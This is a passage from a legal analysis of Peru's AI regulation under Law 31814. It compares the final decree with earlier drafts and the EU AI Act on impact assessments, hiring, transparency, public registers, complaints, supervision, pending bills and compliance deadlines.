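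The groups therefore got half of what they asked for. The split partly matches their European model. Article 27 of the Act requires an assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems, but not from ordinary private employers. However, the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, whoever the customer is, and the decree places no comparable duty on private developers.

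A company that carries out the voluntary assessment must record its findings and corrections, keep the record for at least three years and produce it if a court or authority asks. Skipping the assessment avoids creating this record, so a company that suspects its system is biased, and therefore most needs an assessment, has a reason not to do one. On the other hand, the record could help a careful company defend itself, and the Secretariat is to promote recognition for companies that do assessments.

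Some in Congress want stricter rules. *Ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza*, a bill by Jimenez Heredia of the Fuerza Popular group, would create binding mechanisms for impact assessment and auditing, with special emphasis on high-risk systems.

### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose that a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applications and rejects those below a cut-off.

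Under the May draft, this was a high-risk use and the chain was the implementer. It would have needed an independent evaluation of its risk measures, checks on training data it had probably never seen, a log of every screening session, and a trained person able to correct the results. The software's developer had no duties under Article 16 unless it used the system itself. The chain could have looked for a certified product, or argued that the duties did not apply to it because the draft covered companies only "as far as applicable".

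The November draft probably treated hiring as high-risk, since the texts before and after it both did. Digital Policy Alert's summary mentions risk management, backup systems, algorithmic audits and incident reports, but not hiring. It does not show whether the chain would still have had to meet the ten duties.

Under the decree, using AI to "determine" selection, hiring or dismissal is high-risk. The chain's software plainly does this, because it rejects people without anyone reading their applications. If it only ranked applicants for a recruiter, the chain could argue that the recruiter determined the outcome. That argument is fairly weak, because the decree expressly exempts tools that supplement human judgement in its education entry but not in its hiring entry.

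By September 2027, the chain must have a register, internal policies and staff training, and must tell applicants about the system. The impact assessment is optional. It is less clear whether a human must oversee the rejections. Article 31.4 requires oversight of high-risk systems for decisions that could have a significant impact in "health, education, justice, finance and access to basic programmes and services", a list that does not include employment.

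Law firms differ in what they tell employers about human oversight. DLA Piper's *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru* advises that AI in recruitment requires human oversight, with the power to stop or override the results. It introduces the sectors as examples, using "such as", but the Spanish text has no such words. The Peruvian firm PRCP (2025) published an alert on AI in employment the same day as the decree, and it does not mention Article 31.4. The alert includes human oversight only among the measures a company might take if a voluntary assessment finds risks. PRCP does not state that oversight is optional, and may have left the point out because the alert is short.

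The wording favours the narrower reading. The decree's timetable lists work as a sector separate from health, education, justice and finance, so its drafters could easily have added it to Article 31.4. A hospital or bank that screens job applicants might still fall under the article if hiring counts as having a significant impact in its sector, but a supermarket probably does not.

Following DLA Piper's advice is still safer, because the decree's principles require human supervision of AI systems in general, including the ability to correct or stop them. But unlike Article 31.4, the principles do not specify who must supervise or what training they need. The same gap exists for public employers, whose oversight duty covers the same sectors. A ministry that used the chain's software would at least have to assess its impact before rejecting anyone.

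## Public disclosure, supervision and deadlines

People can challenge an automated decision only if they know that AI was used in making it. The May draft would have required almost every organisation using AI to tell them this, but the decree requires it only for high-risk systems.

### Notice, explanations and labels

Article 19 of the Secretariat's May draft, *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814*, required implementers to tell citizens and consumers, in advance and in simple terms, when they were dealing with AI. If a result significantly affected a person or a company, the implementer had to explain on request how the system worked and which parameters led to the result. It also had to tell people who was responsible for the decision, what rights they had and how to exercise them.

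Access Now and Hiperderecho valued the right to an explanation because it helps people establish who is liable for harm. But they doubted that a rule alone would produce explanations, which depend on technical features that developers must build in from the start. Experts had not agreed on standards for these features. The groups asked the Secretariat to create the necessary mechanisms and to link the right to civil and criminal liability.

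In Article 25 of the decree, the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros limited the disclosure duties to high-risk systems. The developer or implementer must tell users beforehand about the system's purpose, its main functions and the types of decision it can make, while respecting trade secrets. If the system makes decisions that affect human rights, users must also get an explanation of the main criteria and factors, in language they can understand.

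For high-risk systems, this explanation improves on the May version in one way, because nobody has to ask for it. But the decree defines a user as an individual, so a small company refused a loan by a bank's software no longer has a right to an explanation. The decree also drops the duty to identify the person responsible and describe the available remedies. It mentions trade secrets in the paragraph on notice, not the one on explanations. A lender could therefore probably keep its scoring formula secret, but would still have to tell an applicant that missed payments had counted against them.

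The decree subjects systems outside the high-risk list only to a general principle that AI should be clear, explainable and accessible. It generally does not require a shop to tell customers that they are chatting with a machine, although the May draft did and the European AI Act does.

The decree's definitions of developer and implementer include public bodies, and its timetable gives them dates for complying with Article 25. CELE therefore seems to misread the article in criticising it for applying mainly to private companies while the state escapes equivalent duties. CELE's criticism does hold for many municipalities, because compliance is optional for four of the seven municipality types.

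The May draft was weaker on labels for AI-generated content. Under it, the Secretariat would only encourage visible labels on text, images, video and audio that people could mistake for authentic material. Access Now and Hiperderecho objected to the wording, which described generative AI in terms that fit deepfakes better than the technology as a whole.

DataGuidance reported that the November draft required AI-generated content to be tagged. Digital Policy Alert mentioned a provision for visible labelling but did not describe it as mandatory. Neither summary quotes the draft article, so it is unclear whether the Secretariat proposed compulsory labels and later withdrew them.

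Under the decree, the transparency mechanisms for high-risk systems "may" include labels when relevant to a decision or to the interaction with the user, but labels are not compulsory. A fake video of a politician made with an ordinary video generator would therefore usually need no label, though the ban on manipulation might cover it. Osterling's client alert makes labelling sound more binding by including it in what high-risk systems must disclose "when relevant". The Secretariat could clarify this in its guidelines on algorithmic transparency. The May draft gave it 180 working days to write the equivalent guidelines, but the decree sets no deadline.

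### The public list of state systems

Article 8 of the May draft would have required each public body to send the Secretariat a quarterly list of the AI systems it used or was developing, giving at least the type and purpose of each system and the person responsible. The lists would have been permanently available to the public on the PCM's website.

Access Now and Hiperderecho welcomed this and also asked for a free, machine-readable public register, so that researchers could analyse it in bulk. Each entry would also describe the tasks delegated to the system, the data used to train and run it, its security measures and how to use it. Publishing security measures in detail might have helped attackers, but most of the other information would have been fairly harmless.

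The decree omits the quarterly list from public bodies' duties. In the May version, the third final provision, which creates a state website on AI, referred to information that public bodies supplied under Article 8. The decree's version still mentions information from public bodies, but the decree no longer requires them to send any. The two groups had requested the opposite, and the recitals give no reason for the change.

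Public bodies must still include AI projects in their digital government plans and publish the source code of publicly funded systems under an open licence. The code can help a specialist look for errors, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether software helped to cut off their benefits and who was in charge of it. Private companies must keep their registers of high-risk systems "accessible", but the decree does not specify to whom.

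The bill that Jiménez Heredia proposed in February 2026 would go further than the May draft in some ways. The Secretariat would run a compulsory national register of high-risk systems, both public and private. Entries would include safeguards and reported incidents, and the public could read everything except trade secrets, personal data and national security information. But the register would omit the state's lower-risk systems, which the May list would have covered.

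### Where to complain

Article 22 of the May draft required each implementer to set up its own channel for reports of misuse or broken rules. The Secretariat was to issue guidelines on how implementers should handle and answer these reports. Complaints about personal data would go to the data protection authority.

The November draft included "specific channels" for reporting misuse, according to DataGuidance, which does not indicate who would run them. The decree puts the channel on the new state website, where anyone can report a prohibited use or a breach. Children can do so through their parents or guardians. People who believe a system has harmed them can also go directly to the consumer protection and competition agency Indecopi, the police cybercrime division, the data protection authority or another competent body.

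A single website is easier to find than hundreds of company channels, and it spares small firms the cost of running their own. It also lets people report a company without going through that company. However, a company can often correct a mistake faster than a ministry can forward a complaint about it, and the decree does not require companies to respond to complaints. It also sets no deadline for the Secretariat to reply, although the protocol that the Secretariat must write for handling reports could include one.

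### How supervision works

The May draft described supervision in general terms. The Secretariat would supervise the development and use of AI under the articles on risk, following guidelines it would write later. Access Now and Hiperderecho called the Secretariat's power to "evaluate and supervise" vague and asked for a list of specific legal actions.

The decree is more specific. Articles 34 to 36 set out roughly this sequence:

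1. The Secretariat learns of a possible problem through its own monitoring or a report from the public.
2. Its digital security office can request information about how a prohibited or high-risk system works, what risks it creates and whether it complies with the regulation.
3. The office can send recommendations or technical alerts, and coordinate with the teams that respond to digital security incidents.
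4. If public officials have not complied, the Secretariat reports them to the Comptroller General, who heads the state's audit office.
5. If it learns of a suspected violation of intellectual property, data protection, other fundamental rights or other legislation, it informs the authority that can investigate and punish it.

Suppose a private clinic uses AI to decide which patients to see first and does not tell them. A patient reports this on the website. The Secretariat can ask the clinic for information and recommend a notice in the waiting room. If the clinic ignores the recommendation, the Secretariat can refer the case to the data protection authority or the health regulator, but it cannot fine the clinic or order it to switch the system off. The other authority would have to find that the clinic had broken a rule that the authority enforces. At a public hospital, the Secretariat could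 also report the officials responsible to the Comptroller General.

The decree does not explain why the Secretariat cannot impose fines, but the likely reason is that, under Peru's general law on administrative procedure, only a rule with the rank of law can give a public body the power to impose penalties. The supervisory role that Law 31814 gives the Secretariat does not include that power. Fines created by decree would have been even more vulnerable than the bans to the legality objection from Osiptel's reviewers. The May draft did not allow the Secretariat to impose fines either.

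The decree confirms that the penalties in the data protection law apply to AI, so a company that unlawfully trains a model on customers' data risks a fine. Failing to keep a register may carry no penalty, and the decree does not set one for ignoring the Secretariat's requests for information.

The Secretariat may also hear about fewer problems than it would have under the May draft, which required all implementers to report digital security incidents involving AI to the National Digital Security Centre. According to Digital Policy Alert, the November draft also covered incident reporting. The decree requires public bodies to manage such incidents but places no general duty on private companies to report them, although other digital security rules may require them to.

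### Bills to amend the law

Congress could remove the legal obstacle to fines by amending Law 31814. Jiménez Heredia's bill would add an article making breaches of the law and its regulation punishable "under the applicable sectoral administrative regimes". It would not let the Secretariat fine anyone. The bill sets no fine amounts and does not define which breaches count as offences, so a bank regulator whose own rules lack a suitable offence might still be unable to impose fines.

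The bill would also restore or extend protections that the Secretariat dropped or never proposed. People would have a right to know when AI assisted a decision that significantly affected them, whatever the risk level, and in many cases to have a human review the decision. Creators would have to identify synthetic content that could reasonably mislead people about its origin. Developers, suppliers and operators would be liable for damage if they neglected risk management, transparency or human oversight.

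Jhakeline Ugarte Mamani, a member of Congress, filed a much smaller bill in December 2025. The authority must already promote a collaborative AI "ecosystem", and the bill would require that ecosystem to be progressive and protective of rights too. The PCM legal office's *Opinión sobre el Proyecto de Ley N° 13553/2025-CR* (Peñares Flores, 2026) reports that the Secretariat considered this unviable, arguing that the new adjectives would create no powers, duties or consequences. The criticism is fair, though it does not apply to proposals for sanctions. In March, the Justice Ministry's review, *Informe Legal N.° 082-2026-JUS/DGDNCR* (Borda Gonzales, 2026), noted that Congress has wide freedom to amend laws within constitutional limits.

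Two other bills, both titled *Ley que modifica la Ley N° 31814*, would amend the law. Medina Hermosilla's bill (2025) would require the regulation to set a phased timetable for private companies, which the decree had done two months earlier. Reymundo Mercado's bill would add a principle of traceability.

None of the four bills seems to have become law by mid-June 2026, when CELE still described the framework as the 2023 law and the 2025 decree. The Congress that received them ended its term in July. Pending bills normally lapse when a term ends unless the new Congress revives them, and it is unclear whether it has revived any of these.

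### The deadlines

The May draft set deadlines for the Secretariat's own guidelines and website but gave implementers no time to adapt. Access Now and Hiperderecho asked for a timetable that covered existing systems. They cited Peru's transparency law, which set different deadlines for different types of public body to set up websites, and the European AI Act, which allowed six months to comply with its bans and two years to comply with its high-risk duties.

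The decree introduces in stages Article 25 and the separate duties for public bodies and private organisations. All the phase-in periods run from 10 September 2025, the day after publication.

| Due | Public bodies | Private organisations |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Executive, Congress, judiciary and autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
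| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, social health insurance, state-owned companies and certain other entities | Transport, commerce and work; small firms |
| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A to C | Production, agriculture, energy and mining; microenterprises |
| September 2029 | None | All other uses |
| Optional | Municipalities of types D to G | None |

The bans are separate from this timetable and have applied since the decree took effect in January 2026. Organisations had a little over four months before then to stop any prohibited use.

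Private organisations' deadlines depend on the sector in which they use AI, and the sectors overlap. A bank's hiring software could count as finance, which has a 2026 deadline, or as work, which has a 2027 deadline. Public bodies must do an impact assessment before using an AI system, so a ministry could argue that a system already running before September 2026 never needs one.

Access Now and Hiperderecho thought the May draft was written with large companies in mind. They pointed to European measures that help small firms, such as priority access to sandboxes and lower assessment fees, as models. The decree encourages small firms to join the sandbox and promotes funding for them. It also gives them separate deadlines based on annual sales. Small firms, with sales between 150 and 1,700 tax units (roughly 0.8 to 9 million soles), have two years, and microenterprises, with lower sales, have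 three.

This gives a small clinic a year more than a large hospital, but in other sectors small firms get less time than large ones. Read literally, the timetable gives a small mining company until 2027 and a large one until 2028. For uses outside the listed sectors, small firms have two years and large companies have four. The government presumably did not intend this, and could correct it by letting small firms use whichever deadline is later.

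### Implementation in 2026

The first group of deadlines has passed, so ministries and courts should now have policies on AI and human oversight of the high-risk decisions that the decree covers, and large banks and private hospitals should have registers of their high-risk systems.

The government also had deadlines. The Secretariat had 180 working days, until around the beginning of June 2026, to approve ethical guidelines. The PCM had until September 2026 to approve a national AI strategy to 2030 and a separate strategy on data governance. Drafts of both strategies existed by September 2025, when León Pacheco used them to assess how ready the state was. It is unclear whether the guidelines and the final strategies came out on time.

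The figures León Pacheco collected suggest that many public bodies started from a weak position. The draft data strategy rated the state's data management at 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 11% of ministries had a data governance officer, according to a 2025 survey cited in the draft AI strategy. Under the decree, these officers are supposed to promote good data and prevent bias in AI systems. By July 2025, 96 of 378 public bodies had not opened an account on the national open data platform. These figures predate the decree's deadlines, so some ministries may have caught up since.

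It is also unclear whether any referral from the Secretariat has led to a penalty. Such cases could be hard to identify, because one that began with a report on the AI website might appear only as an ordinary data protection or consumer case. The decree requires the Secretariat to report to Congress's science committee by the end of March each year, whereas the May draft had it report to the PCM, its own parent body. The report due in March 2027 should be the first to cover the September 2026 deadlines. It must describe progress on AI services and the national strategy, but the decree does not require it to include the number of complaints, referrals or penalties.
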